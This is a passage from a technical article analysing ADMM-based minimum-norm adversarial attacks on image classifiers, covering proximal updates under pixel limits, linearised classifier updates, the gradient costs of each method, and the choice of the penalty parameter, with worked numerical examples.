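Matyasko and Chau (2021) used this route without ADMM in *PDPGD*, a minimum-norm attack. It alternates a gradient step on the classification loss with a proximal step on the norm, so it needs the same operators. An ADMM attack could do the same. Zhao and colleagues call the time Adam spends on the distance subproblem negligible, and it probably is compared with the time spent on the network, so accuracy is a better reason to switch. The gradient of the ℓ∞ norm acts only on the largest entry at each step, so Adam reduces one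 entry, then another, and tends to hover around the solution. On ImageNet, the initial learning rate was 0.002 and the average ℓ∞ distance of the finished perturbations was 0.0059. Unless the steps became much smaller during the run, the error could have been a noticeable part of the distance.

### When clipping is exact

The formulas so far do not include the pixel limits. Enforcing them in the distance subproblem, as the 2019 attack does, means keeping each δᵢ between −xᵢ and 1 − xᵢ. The obvious approach is to compute the update as before and then clip each δᵢ to this range.

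The earlier pixel with value 0.9 can rise by at most 0.1. If vᵢ = 1.2 and ρ = 2, then without this limit the ℓ1 update is 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7 and the squared ℓ2 update is 0.6. Clipping both to 0.1 gives the correct updates because each one-variable problem is convex. Clipping is also correct for the elastic net, for the same reason.

Soft thresholding must come before clipping. Clipping first would turn 1.2 into 0.1, and soft thresholding would then turn 0.1 into 0. For ℓ1, the objective is 1.44 at δᵢ = 0, but only 0.1 + 1.21 = 1.31 at δᵢ = 0.1. *On the Design of Black-box Adversarial Examples* uses the correct order for ℓ1 and the elastic net.

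For ℓ0, though, clipping afterwards can give the wrong answer. In an appendix to that paper, Zhao and colleagues apply hard thresholding and then clip. They weight the distance by γ, which changes the threshold from 2/ρ to 2γ/ρ. With γ = 1 and the same pixel, vᵢ² = 1.44 exceeds 2γ/ρ = 1, so the rule keeps the entry and clips it to 0.1. The objective is then 1 + (0.1 − 1.2)² = 2.21, whereas setting the entry to zero would have given 1.2² = 1.44. The error arises because the threshold test assumes the entry can stay at 1.2, but clipping it to 0.1 adds squared error without reducing the ℓ0 penalty.

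The correction is simple. Let uᵢ be vᵢ clipped to its limits, which is the best nonzero value available. Keeping it costs 1 + (ρ/2)(uᵢ − vᵢ)², and dropping it costs (ρ/2)vᵢ². The exact update therefore returns uᵢ if

vᵢ² − (uᵢ − vᵢ)² > 2/ρ

and zero if the left side is smaller. With a weight γ on the distance, the right side becomes 2γ/ρ. Ye and Li (2025), in *Proximal Iterative Hard Thresholding Algorithm for Sparse Group ℓ0-Regularized Optimization*, state this rule, and it goes back at least to *Iterative Hard Thresholding Methods for l0 Regularized Convex Cone Programming* (2012). For the pixel above, the left side is 1.44 − 1.21 = 0.23, so the entry becomes zero. It would survive only if vᵢ exceeded 5.05. That can still happen in the course of an attack, because s accumulates for as long as the copies disagree.

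*Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization* (2019) uses the same quantity for a related problem, in which the attacker may change only a fixed number of entries. It ranks the entries by vᵢ² − (uᵢ − vᵢ)² and keeps those with the highest scores. If one entry has v = 1.2 and a limit of 0.1, and another has v = 0.5 and a limit of at least 0.5, their scores are 0.23 and 0.25, so the second ranks higher despite its smaller v.

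How much the error matters depends on the images. Zhao and colleagues report ℓ0 results for handwritten digits, where most pixels are completely black. If v would make a black pixel darker, clipping correctly returns zero. If v would make it brighter, the pixel can use the whole range, so the two rules disagree only when v is greater than 1 and 2γ/ρ lies between 2v − 1 and v². For v = 1.5, this interval is 2 to 2.25. The error is therefore probably rare for these digits. It would be more common in photographs, where many pixels are near a limit but not at it. It would be even more common on ImageNet, where the same attack caps every change at 0.05.

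Clipping is not exact for ℓ∞ either, because a limit on one pixel affects the best cap for all the others. In the earlier example with v = (3, 1, −0.5) and ρ = 1, suppose that the first entry can be at most 0.1 and that the limits on the other two have no effect. Capping and then clipping gives (0.1, 1, −0.5), with an objective value of 5.21. The cap was 2 because of the first entry, which no longer determines the norm. The other two entries must now exceed the cap by a total of 1, which puts it at 0.25. The exact update is therefore (0.1, 0.25, −0.25), with an objective value of 4.77.

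In general, for a given t, the best δᵢ is vᵢ clipped to [−t, t] and to the pixel limits. The objective is still convex in t, so a solver can find the best t by bisection, repeatedly halving an interval that contains it. The plain ℓ2 norm has the same difficulty, since each entry's update depends on the length of the whole vector. Matyasko and Chau clip after the proximal step for every norm, which is exact for ℓ1 but not in general for the others. The 2019 ADMM attack does not minimise the ℓ∞ distance, because it already limits the largest change to ε.

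### The cost of each update

For an image with n pixel values, the work is as follows.

| Distance | Without pixel limits | Extra work for exact pixel limits |
|---|---|---|
| Squared ℓ2 | n multiplications | clip each entry |
| ℓ1 | n comparisons and subtractions | clip each entry |
| Elastic net | as ℓ1, plus n multiplications | clip each entry |
| ℓ0 | n squares and comparisons | clip each entry before comparing |
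| ℓ∞ | a sort, about n log n steps | bisection instead of the sort, a few dozen passes over n entries |

The ℓ∞ update does not need a complete sort. Repeatedly splitting the entries into larger and smaller ones, as quicksort does, takes a number of steps proportional to n on average, though up to n² in the worst case. Linehan and Balan also trained a small neural network to estimate t without sorting, from summary statistics of v such as its largest and smallest entries.

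Such an approximation is of little use in an attack. The ImageNet classifier in the 2018 experiments takes images of 299 by 299 pixels in three colours, or 268,203 values. Sorting them takes roughly 5 million comparisons, while 1,000 steps of Adam make 268 million updates to individual values. Even the sort adds little computation, as Matyasko and Chau point out, because a network usually has far more parameters than its input has pixel values, and every gradient of the classification loss requires a forward and a backward pass through the network.

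## The classifier update and the cost of an iteration

The distance update needs only a few operations per pixel value, but the classifier update has to run the network. Write u for δ + s, the point towards which the quadratic term pulls z. With the weighted loss, the classifier subproblem is

minimise c·max(M_t(x + z), −κ) + (ρ/2)‖z − u‖₂² over z.

Zhao and colleagues take a thousand or more gradient steps on this problem in every ADMM iteration, while Xu and colleagues take one. Linearising the logits instead of the loss turns the subproblem into a projection that an attack can compute exactly.

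### An inner loop of gradient steps

Each step of the inner loop starts with a forward pass through the network, which gives the logits and so identifies the rival class j with the highest score. A backward pass then gives the gradient of the margin, ∇h_j − ∇h_t. While the margin is above −κ, the gradient of the whole objective is

c(∇h_j − ∇h_t) + ρ(z − u).

Once the margin falls below −κ, the first term is zero and the step only moves z back towards u. Because the 2018 attack searches over q rather than z, it also multiplies each entry by 2p(1 − p), where p is the current value of that pixel.

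Adam divides a running average of these gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares, so each entry of q moves by roughly the learning rate, whether its gradient is large or small. In the ℓ2 attack on ImageNet, the rate is 0.002, so a mid-grey pixel changes by about 0.001 per step, a quarter of the smallest difference an 8-bit image can store.

These steps add up quickly:

| Attack | ADMM iterations | Inner steps | Repetitions in a parameter search | Gradients per attack |
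|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADMM, ℓ2 | 10 | 1,000 | 9 values of c | 90,000 |
| ADMM, ℓ0 | 10 | 1,000 | 9 values of ρ | 90,000 |
| ADMM, ℓ1 | 80 | 2,000 | none | 160,000 |
| ADMM, ℓ∞ | 100 | 2,000 | none | 200,000 |
| Carlini–Wagner, ℓ2 | – | up to 1,000 | 9 values of c | up to 9,000 |

The ADMM rows use the settings of Zhao and colleagues, and the last row uses Xu and colleagues' settings for the Carlini–Wagner attack. The ℓ∞ figure excludes the 100,000 Adam steps on the distance subproblem because they do not involve the network. On ImageNet, the 2018 experiments attacked 100 images with nine target classes each, which comes to 81 million gradients for ℓ2 and 180 million for ℓ∞.

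Comparing ten ADMM iterations with a thousand iterations of gradient descent leaves out most of the computation in the ADMM attack. *AttackBench* avoids comparing attacks by iterations because some attacks restart or tune their own parameters within each iteration. Instead, it counts forward and backward passes separately and gives every attack the same maximum number of passes. The ADMM ℓ2 attack makes 180,000 passes per image and target, compared with at most 18,000 for Carlini and Wagner's.

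The 2018 comparison between the two attacks probably included this tenfold difference. Zhao and colleagues do not list their settings for the Carlini–Wagner attack, but their ℓ2 distances for it on CIFAR-10 are identical to those reported by Xu and colleagues, which suggests that both groups ran it the same way. Some of ADMM's advantage in distance may therefore come from a longer search rather than from the splitting.

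Much of that search is probably unnecessary, because δ and s are still changing in the early iterations and an accurate z for their current values is soon out of date.

### One gradient per iteration

Linearised ADMM drops the inner loop. Write ℓ(z) for the weighted loss, z_k for the value of z at the start of iteration k, and g for the gradient of ℓ at z_k. Xu and colleagues replace the loss with its linear approximation at z_k and add a second quadratic term that keeps z near z_k:

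minimise gᵀ(z − z_k) + (η_k/2)‖z − z_k‖₂² + (ρ/2)‖z − u‖₂² over z.

The objective is now a simple quadratic. Setting its gradient to zero gives g + η_k(z − z_k) + ρ(z − u) = 0, so

z = (η_k z_k + ρu − g)/(η_k + ρ).

The new z is a weighted average of the old z and u, minus a multiple of the loss gradient. Rearranging the formula gives

z = z_k − (g + ρ(z_k − u))/(η_k + ρ),

which is one step of ordinary gradient descent on the original subproblem, with step size 1/(η_k + ρ). Xu and colleagues describe all their subproblems as analytically solvable, but for z this is true only of the replacement. The original classifier subproblem remains unsolved, and the attack relies on later iterations to make up for it.

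In their full attack z has ties to three other copies, so the formula becomes

z = (η_k z_k + ρ(δ + s + w + s_w + y + s_y) − g)/(η_k + 3ρ).

The paper's appendix gives the correct version of the update to implement. Because of a misprint, the version in the main text uses the points from which the attack computes δ, w and y instead of the points computed afterwards.

The 2018 attack's change of variables would rule out such a formula, because (ρ/2)‖z − u‖₂² is not quadratic in q.

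### Why the extra term grows

Linearised ADMM can work without the η_k term. Mei, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *ADMM and Linearized ADMM for Weakly Convex Minimization*, use the step

z = u − g/ρ,

and prove that it works under explicit conditions on ρ. They adopt it because an inner solver can take up most of the running time. Their proof, however, requires the linearised function to be smooth and convex. The loss in an attack is not convex when it contains a deep network, and it has a kink where the margin reaches −κ.

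Without the η_k term, the kink in the loss can by itself prevent convergence. In the single-pixel example, with D(δ) = δ², margin 4 − 10δ, ρ = 1 and c = 0.08, the loss has slope −0.8 below the boundary at 0.4 and slope 0 above it. The first update sends z to 0.8, twice as far as necessary, because the linear approximation has no kink. On the next update the slope is zero, and z falls to −0.27. Soon z alternates indefinitely between 0.7 and −0.3, while δ alternates between 0.5 and −0.1.

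Raising ρ to 10 stops the oscillation here, but ρ also determines how heavily differences between the copies are penalized and how far the distance update shrinks δ. The η_k term shortens the step without changing either of these. With ρ = 1 and η_k = 5√k, z takes the values 0.13, 0.21, 0.26 and 0.30 and continues towards 0.4 without overshooting.

A constant η would be enough in this case, but not with a larger loss weight. With c = 0.5, the slope of the loss is −5 below the boundary and 0 above it. Holding the pixel at 0.4 against the pull of the distance term would require a slope of −0.8, which the loss never has. So z keeps crossing the boundary, and each time it is below 0.4, the loss pushes it up by 5/(η_k + ρ). If η_k is constant, the push never shrinks. With η_k = 5√k, it is 0.83 in the first iteration, 0.10 in the hundredth and 0.01 in the ten-thousandth.

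η_k must not grow too fast either. If it grew like k², the step sizes would have a finite sum, and z could stall before it reached the boundary. With η_k proportional to √k, the sum of the step sizes over K iterations grows in proportion to √K, so z can still move any distance. The square root is a common compromise in stochastic ADMM, where noisy gradients make shrinking steps necessary. It is also useful when the attacker can only estimate gradients from queries.

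Xu and colleagues set ρ = 1 and start η_k at 5. With the three ties, their step size is 1/8 in the first iteration and 1/53 in the hundredth. They set the weight c to 0.5 for handwritten digits, 0.25 for CIFAR-10 and 2.5 for ImageNet. Unlike Adam, this update does not rescale the gradient, so if a network's logits are ten times as large, the loss moves z ten times as far. A value of c chosen for one network can therefore be unsuitable for another.

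At one gradient per iteration, the 90,000 gradients of the 2018 ℓ2 attack would be enough for 90,000 linearised iterations. Each iteration would make less progress on z than a full inner loop, but it would use the latest δ and s.

### Linearising the logits

The step length of linearised ADMM depends on c, ρ and η_k, none of which measures the distance to the boundary. The size of the margin contains that information, but linearising the whole loss discards it. An attack can keep it by linearising only the logits and leaving the misclassification requirement unchanged.

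Suppose first that only one rival class j matters. Let a = ∇h_j − ∇h_t at x + z_k, and let m be the score of class j minus that of the target at the same point. The linearised requirement is

m + aᵀ(z − z_k) ≤ 0.

The points that satisfy it form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. When the indicator replaces the loss again, the classifier update must find the point in this half-space nearest to u.

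Let r = m + aᵀ(u − z_k), the linearised margin at u. If r ≤ 0, u already satisfies the requirement and z = u. Otherwise z has to move until the margin has fallen by r. Movement at right angles to a does not change the linearised margin, so the shortest route follows −a. A move of −τa lowers the margin by τ‖a‖₂², which gives τ = r/‖a‖₂² and

z = u − (r/‖a‖₂²)a.

For example, suppose an image has two pixels, u is zero, the margin for "ostrich" is 3.9 and a = (−30, −40). Then ‖a‖₂² = 2,500 and z = (0.047, 0.062). The length of z is 3.9/50 = 0.078, the margin divided by the length of its gradient. Neither c nor ρ appears in the formula, and multiplying every logit by ten leaves z unchanged because r and a both grow tenfold.

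If the attack keeps the weighted loss with κ = 0, the solution is almost the same:

z = u − min(c/ρ, r/‖a‖₂²)a when r > 0.

The first quantity in the minimum equals the step length of Mei and colleagues, and the second stops z at the linearised boundary. In the single-pixel example with c = 0.08, z now stops at 0.4 instead of overshooting to 0.8, as it would with the first quantity alone.

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) describes an older attack based on this projection. The attack linearises the classifier at the current image, projects that image onto the boundary of the linearised classifier, and repeats from the new point until the label changes, which usually took fewer than three iterations. Because the steps tend to end exactly on the boundary, the attack then lengthens the whole perturbation by 2 per cent. In the notation used here, DeepFool projects z_k,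 while ADMM would project δ + s, which also depends on the distance copy and the accumulated disagreement.

The difference matters after the first step. DeepFool always takes the shortest route from the current point to the boundary, and nothing keeps it near the original image. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, correct this without ADMM. They project both the current point and the original image onto the linearised boundary and take a weighted average of the results. When they find an adversarial example, they move a tenth of the way back towards the original image and continue. In ADMM, the distance update would pull the point towards the original image.

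A linear approximation is reliable only near the point where the gradient was computed. Even for a ReLU network, which is piecewise linear, the linear regions may be small, and a projection from a distant u can land where the approximation is poor. The term (η_k/2)‖z − z_k‖₂² also helps here and adds almost no computation. Its sum with (ρ/2)‖z − u‖₂² is, up to a constant, a single quadratic centred on (η_k z_k + ρu)/(η_k + ρ), so the attack projects this weighted average instead of u.

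### The boundary and the pixel limits together

If the classifier copy must also stay within the pixel limits, projecting onto the half-space and then clipping can undo the attack. In the two-pixel example, suppose the second pixel can rise by only 0.02. Clipping (0.047, 0.062) gives (0.047, 0.02), where the linearised margin is still 1.7. The exact solution sets the second pixel to 0.02, which lowers the margin by 0.8, and raises the first to 0.103 to remove the remaining 3.1.

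In general, the attack finds such answers by clipping each entry of u − τa to its limits and searching for the smallest τ ≥ 0 that brings the linearised margin down to zero. The margin never rises as τ grows, so bisection works. An exact method sorts the values of τ at which entries reach their limits, which takes about n log n steps for n pixel values. Croce and Hein use a projection of this complexity for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, and note that it takes much less computation than running the network unless the network is shallow. DeepFool uses the simpler rule of projecting and then clipping.

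Sometimes no valid image reaches the linearised boundary. Croce and Hein then move every pixel to the limit that lowers the margin, which gives the valid image closest to that boundary. An ADMM attack could do the same, or it could enforce the limits only in the distance subproblem and project z without them.

### When many classes matter

In a targeted attack, the target class must outscore every other class, not just the one that currently scores highest. With C classes, each of the other C − 1 classes gives one linear inequality, and the points that satisfy all of them form a polyhedron. The classifier update is then a projection onto this polyhedron, which is a convex problem with a unique solution if the polyhedron is not empty.

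Projecting onto one half-space at a time may not be enough. Suppose that u is zero and "ostrich" trails "cat" by 1 and "dog" by 0.5, with margin gradients (−10, 0) for "cat" and (6, −8) for "dog". The nearest point where "ostrich" ties with "cat" is (0.1, 0), but there "dog" leads "ostrich" by 1.1. The nearest point that satisfies both inequalities is (0.1, 0.1375).

An untargeted attack is easier, even though its success set is not convex, because it succeeds when any other class overtakes the correct one. The perturbed input can therefore lie in any of C − 1 half-spaces. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compute the distance to each boundary and project onto the nearest. For ℓ2, this distance is the absolute difference between the two scores divided by the length of the gradient of that difference.

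For the targeted attack, stack the margin gradients as the rows of a matrix A and the linearised margins at u in a vector r. The problem is

minimise ½‖z − u‖₂² over z, subject to r + A(z − u) ≤ 0.

Give each inequality a multiplier μ_j ≥ 0. Setting the gradient of the Lagrangian with respect to z to zero gives

z = u − Aᵀμ.

The update is therefore a combination of the margin gradients, and only their weights remain unknown. Substituting this back into the Lagrangian leaves

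minimise ½μᵀ(AAᵀ)μ − rᵀμ over μ ≥ 0.

This problem has one unknown per rival class, however many pixels the image has. For the rivals that end up exactly level with the target, the weights solve the linear system (AAᵀ)μ = r, restricted to those rivals. For the others the weights are zero. In the example, the system is

100μ₁ − 60μ₂ = 1

−60μ₁ + 100μ₂ = 0.5

with the solution μ₁ = 0.0203 and μ₂ = 0.0172, which gives z = (0.1, 0.1375) as before.

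On ImageNet, where each image has 268,203 values, a dense 268,203 by 268,203 matrix would take 288 GB in single precision. The matrix AAᵀ for 999 rivals is only 999 by 999 and takes 4 MB.

The attack must first compute A, whose 999 rows of 268,203 values take up 1.07 GB at four bytes per value, for a single image and a single iteration. Computing A takes one forward pass and, with ordinary backpropagation, the equivalent of 999 backward passes. Compared with 1,000 steps of Adam, the update may be more accurate, but it saves little more than the forward passes. It also requires multiplying A by its transpose, which takes 134 billion multiplications even if the attack computes only half of the symmetric result.

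The time and memory needed for Croce and Hein's untargeted attack also grow with the number of classes. They solve this by choosing one likely wrong class in advance and linearising only the boundary between it and the correct class, so the time and memory needed to compute a gradient no longer depend on the number of classes. The attack still accepts any misclassification, and restarts can target the next most likely classes. With the ten most likely classes, this version almost always gave stronger results than the original on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, though the original was usually better on handwritten digits.

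A targeted ADMM attack could use a similar shortcut. It would start with only the leading rival, project, and then run a forward pass to check whether another class now leads. If so, it would add that class and project again. If few rivals come close to the target, A needs only a few rows. With five rivals, it takes up 5.4 MB.

### Generic convex solvers

Once the subproblem is convex, a general-purpose solver could take it over. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, considered this for a minimum-norm attack that starts from an adversarial image and moves along the boundary towards the original. Each step solves

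minimise ‖x − x̃ − d‖ₚ over d, subject to x̃ + d ∈ [0,1]ⁿ, bᵀd = v and ‖d‖₂² ≤ R,

where x̃ is the current image and d the next step. The equation bᵀd = v places the new image on the linearised boundary, and R limits the step to a region where the linearisation is trustworthy.

They reject two solvers that could handle such problems, ECOS and SCS, as too slow and numerically unstable in high dimensions. SCS is itself based on ADMM. *Conic Optimization via Operator Splitting and Homogeneous Self-Dual Embedding* (2013) describes how it rewrites a convex problem and its dual as a search for a point in both a flat set and a cone. Each iteration solves a system of linear equations and projects onto the cone. SCS is designed for modest accuracy on large problems, and it solved a randomly generated one with 4.8 million variables in 240 iterations.

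SCS can therefore handle an image with 268,203 values, but an attack has to solve a new problem of this kind at every step, and a general-purpose solver makes little use of the problem's simple structure. If clipping enforces the pixel limits, only two multipliers remain unknown, one for the boundary and one for the step size. Brendel and colleagues wrote their own solvers based on the dual problem and found that these added little to the running time of an ordinary gradient attack.

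Their judgment of SCS applies to a subproblem that combines the norm, the boundary, the pixel limits and the step limit, so it does not count against using ADMM for the attack as a whole. ADMM puts the norm in the distance subproblem, which leaves a Euclidean projection for z. For a single rival, this projection has the formula given above.

Attacks that follow a linearised boundary can also need far fewer gradients than an inner Adam loop. The ℓ2 attack of Brendel and colleagues generally came close to its final distance after 10 to 20 queries to the network, while Carlini and Wagner's often needed several hundred iterations. The 2018 and 2019 ADMM papers do not linearise the logits and contain no such result.

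### Time and memory on a large image

In their ImageNet experiments, Zhao and colleagues attacked Inception v3, which performs 5 to 6 billion multiplications in a forward pass. A backward pass to the pixels takes about as many again. The distance update for ℓ1 or squared ℓ2, the dual update and the final arithmetic of a linearised z-update together take about ten operations per pixel value, or 2.7 million in all. The network therefore accounts for more than 99.9 per cent of the arithmetic, even when an iteration uses a single gradient.

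The copies need little memory too. Each vector of 268,203 values takes 1.07 MB in single precision, so δ, z, s, a gradient and Adam's two running averages together take 6.4 MB. The network's weights and the intermediate results stored for the backward pass take far more.

Published running times for related attacks are old and hard to compare, and none of those given here is for ADMM. In 2015, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues needed 0.8 seconds for one ImageNet image on GoogLeNet with a GTX 750 Ti graphics card. Croce and Hein report 3,691 seconds for the Carlini–Wagner attack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and 1,209 seconds for their own attack with ten restarts. On a reduced version of ImageNet, their attack took 2,268 seconds for 50 images under ℓ2 or ℓ∞, or about 45 seconds per image.

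Gradient counts are a better guide because they don't depend on the hardware. If a forward and a backward pass together take 10 milliseconds, the 2018 ℓ2 attack takes 15 minutes for one image and one target class, the ℓ∞ attack takes 33 minutes, and the Carlini–Wagner attack takes at most 90 seconds. Processing images in batches lowers the time per image, and Zhao and colleagues ran the ℓ∞ attack in batches of 90. But batching helps every attack that uses it, so an ADMM attack has to use fewer gradients to close the gap.

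## The dual update and the penalty parameter

After computing both copies, ADMM ends the iteration with its cheapest step:

s ← s + δ − z

This step affects the next iteration, where the distance update starts from z − s and the classifier update from δ + s. If δ is 0.1 below z at some pixel, s falls by 0.1 there, which raises the starting point for the next δ by 0.1 and lowers the one for the next z by the same amount. If δ is still below z after that, s falls again and the correction grows.

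Engineers call this integral control. A heater whose power depends only on the current temperature error settles slightly below the set temperature, because at zero error it would produce no heat. A controller that also adds up past errors can hold the temperature exactly.

### Why the quadratic penalty leaves a gap

On its own, the quadratic term in the augmented Lagrangian works like the first heater. Without the dual variable, and for a differentiable D, the distance update ends where

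∇D(δ) = ρ(z − δ).

If the copies agreed, the right side would be zero, so ∇D(δ) would also be zero. That happens only at δ = 0, where the image is unchanged. For any other δ, the copies must differ, and the gap between them is ∇D(δ)/ρ. A larger ρ shrinks the gap, but no finite ρ eliminates it. The same argument works for ℓ1 and ℓ∞, with subgradients (the possible slopes at a kink) in place of gradients.

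With the dual variable, the condition becomes

∇D(δ) = ρ(z − δ) − ρs.

Now the copies can agree at a nonzero δ if −ρs equals the gradient of D there. In the single-pixel example, D was δ² and the boundary was at 0.4, where the gradient is 0.8, so s tended towards −0.8.

### A two-pixel example

Suppose an image has two pixels and the classifier gives the target class when the perturbation δ satisfies 2δ₁ + δ₂ ≥ 2. The attack minimises ‖δ‖₁ under this condition, with no limits on the pixel values. Changing the first pixel has twice the effect of changing the second, so the best perturbation is (1, 0), with norm 1.

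Suppose ρ = 1 and the iteration starts from z = s = 0. The distance update soft-thresholds z − s at 1. The classifier update projects δ + s onto the half-space by adding one fifth of the shortfall times the vector (2, 1).

In the first iteration, δ is (0, 0), which falls short by 2, so z = 0.4 · (2, 1) = (0.8, 0.4) and s = (−0.8, −0.4). In the second iteration, z − s is (1.6, 0.8), and thresholding gives δ = (0.6, 0). The classifier update then starts from δ + s = (−0.2, −0.4), which falls short by 2.8, and moves to z = (0.92, 0.16).

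| Iteration | δ | z | s | ‖δ‖₁ | ‖z‖₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (0.8, 0.4) | (−0.8, −0.4) | 0 | 1.2 |
| 2 | (0.6, 0) | (0.92, 0.16) | (−1.12, −0.56) | 0.6 | 1.08 |
| 3 | (1.04, 0) | (1.008, −0.016) | (−1.088, −0.544) | 1.04 | 1.024 |
| 4 | (1.096, 0) | (1.019, −0.038) | (−1.011, −0.506) | 1.096 | 1.058 |
| 5 | (1.030, 0) | (1.006, −0.012) | (−0.987, −0.493) | 1.030 | 1.018 |
| 6 | (0.993, 0) | (0.999, 0.003) | (−0.993, −0.496) | 0.993 | 1.001 |
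| Limit | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (−1, −0.5) | 1 | 1 |

The first z is the successful point closest to the origin in Euclidean distance, but its ℓ1 norm is 20 per cent too large. The thresholding then moves the perturbation onto the first pixel. The distance copy overshoots in iterations 3 to 5 because s went past −1 while δ was still too small, and s takes a few iterations to come back. Every z meets the classifier's requirement, but the distance copy does not meet it in iterations 1, 2 and 6.

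Without the dual variable, δ would stay at zero in this attack, because both entries of (0.8, 0.4) are below the threshold of 1. A larger ρ lowers the threshold, and for ρ above 1.25 the penalty alone brings δ to (1 − 1.25/ρ, 0). With ρ = 10, δ is (0.875, 0) and z is (0.975, 0.05). The gap z − δ is (1, 0.5)/ρ, which equals the limit of −s in ADMM with the same ρ.

### What the dual variable measures

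In every row of the table, s is a negative multiple of (2, 1), the gradient of the constraint. The dual update sets s to δ + s − z, the point before projection minus the point after it, and a projection onto a half-space always moves along the constraint gradient. In ADMM, the optimality condition for z holds after every exact update, while the condition for δ holds only in the limit.

The limit of s is −μ/ρ times the constraint gradient, where μ = 0.5 is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier. The multiplier is the rate at which the smallest norm rises as the classifier constraint tightens. If the classifier required 2δ₁ + δ₂ ≥ 2.2 instead of 2, the smallest norm would rise by 0.5 · 0.2, to 1.1.

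The individual entries of −ρs, here (1, 0.5), also show which pixels are worth changing. Under ℓ1, an entry of 1 means that the pixel is worth changing, and a smaller entry means that the attack leaves it unchanged. The second pixel would need twice its current influence on the classifier for changing it to be as effective as changing the first.

The multiplier also gives the smallest loss weight c that would work if a weighted loss replaced the hard requirement. In this case, that weight is 0.5. In the single-pixel example, dividing ρs (−0.8) by the gradient of the margin (−10) gives 0.08, the value of c at which that attack first succeeded.

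With a neural network, the constraint gradient changes from one image to another, so s has this meaning only once the iterates have settled. Before then, s may still include disagreements that accumulated when the perturbations were quite different.

### Published values of ρ

The penalty parameters in the published attacks range from 0.1 to 2,000.

| Attack | ρ | Effect of one distance update |
|---|---|---|
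| Zhao and colleagues, squared ℓ2 | 20 | shrinks every entry by 9 per cent |
| Zhao and colleagues, ℓ1, handwritten digits | 10 | takes up to 0.1 off every entry |
| Zhao and colleagues, ℓ1, CIFAR-10 | 300 | takes up to 0.0033 off every entry |
| Zhao and colleagues, ℓ1, ImageNet | 2,000 | takes up to 0.0005 off every entry |
| Zhao and colleagues, ℓ∞ | 0.1 | takes up to 10 in total off the largest entries |
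| Xu and colleagues, squared ℓ2 with groups | 1 | shrinks every entry by two thirds |

The table leaves out the ℓ0 attack, which searches for ρ.

Much of this range comes from the difference between the norms. The ℓ1 update reduces the magnitude of each entry by up to 1/ρ, whereas the ℓ∞ update takes at most 1/ρ in total off the largest entries. With ρ = 0.1, the ℓ1 update would have a threshold of 10, ten times the full range of a pixel. With ρ = 2,000, the ℓ∞ update would take a total of only 0.0005 off the whole image.

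The size of the changes also matters. In the ℓ1 attacks of Zhao and colleagues with random target classes, the largest change to any pixel value averaged 0.99 on the digits, 0.18 on CIFAR-10 and 0.078 on ImageNet. The threshold of 0.1 used for the digits is therefore larger than every change in a typical ImageNet perturbation. The dual variable would eventually compensate, but only after accumulating.

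The appropriate ρ also depends on the pixel units. If pixels ran from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, every perturbation would be 255 times as large, and so would its ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm. The squared disagreement would grow by a factor of 255², so ρ would have to be 255 times smaller to keep the same balance. For squared ℓ2, both terms grow by 255² and ρ can stay the same. The ℓ0 count does not change, so ρ must fall by a factor of 255². *ADMM Penalty Parameter Selection by Residual Balancing* (Wohlberg, 2017) gives the general rule that multiplying the objective by α and the constraint by β requires multiplying ρ by α/β². The objective here includes the classification loss, so c needs rescaling too.

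### Too large or too small

With ρ = 100, both copies in the two-pixel attack are at (0.804, 0.392) after three iterations. Their agreement makes the attack look finished, but their ℓ1 norm is 1.196, above the minimum of 1 at (1, 0). Because the threshold is only 0.01, the copies move along the boundary together, lowering the norm by just 0.002 per iteration, and need about a hundred iterations to reach (1, 0). With ρ = 0.1, δ stays at zero for the first 12 iterations while s builds up to the threshold of 10. By the 17th iteration, δ is within about 1 per cent of the answer.

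Xu and colleagues describe the same trade-off in their attack: a larger ρ can make ADMM converge faster but usually gives larger perturbations. On a convex problem, ρ affects how fast ADMM converges but not the minimum norm it reaches. The perturbations could be larger because ADMM stops while the copies are still moving, or because the network is non-convex and different values of ρ can lead to different local solutions. Xu and colleagues do not distinguish between these two causes.

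For their ℓ2 attack, Zhao and colleagues found that changing ρ made little difference. They attribute this to the search over c, which can offset a change in ρ because the classifier update depends only on c/ρ. But the distance update depends on ρ itself. If the boundary is flat and ρ = 20, the part of the perturbation parallel to the boundary shrinks by 9 per cent per iteration, so the attack's ten iterations remove only about 60 per cent of it.

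In the ℓ0 attack, ρ sets the minimum size of a nonzero change, so it affects both which perturbations the attack can converge to and how quickly it converges.

### Residual balancing

An attack can also adjust ρ as it runs. Residual balancing, a rule from 2000, compares the primal residual, which is the disagreement δ − z, with the dual residual, which is ρ times the change in z since the last iteration. The dual residual measures how far δ is from satisfying its optimality condition, because the distance update used the old z. At ρ = 100, the copies in the example agree from the third iteration, so the primal residual is zero. The attack is not finished, however, because the dual residual has length 0.45.

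A larger ρ tends to reduce the primal residual and increase the dual one. The usual version of the rule is:

- if the primal residual is more than 10 times as long as the dual residual, double ρ;
- if the dual residual is more than 10 times as long as the primal residual, halve ρ;
- otherwise, leave ρ unchanged.

When ρ changes, s must be rescaled to keep the Lagrange multipliers ρs the same, so doubling ρ means halving s. Suppose the two-pixel attack has reached its solution with ρ = 1 and s = (−1, −0.5), and ρ then doubles. With s halved, z − s is (1.5, 0.25), the new threshold is 0.5 and δ stays at (1, 0). Without halving s, z − s would be (2, 0.5) and δ would jump to (1.5, 0). Xu and colleagues avoid this problem by storing the unscaled multipliers ρs.

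When the two-pixel attack starts at ρ = 100 and applies the rule after every iteration, it halves ρ six times, to 1.56. The distance copy is within 1 per cent of the answer after 11 iterations instead of about a hundred.

This works less well in some units. Wohlberg shows that the two residuals can scale differently, so the rule can behave differently on two versions of the same problem. In an ℓ1 attack, changing the pixel range from [0, 1] to [0, 255] requires a ρ 255 times smaller. The primal residual becomes 255 times as large, while the dual residual is unchanged. Residuals that were balanced now look badly unbalanced, and the rule raises ρ even though it is already correct. With squared ℓ2, both residuals grow by a factor of 255, so the problem does not arise.

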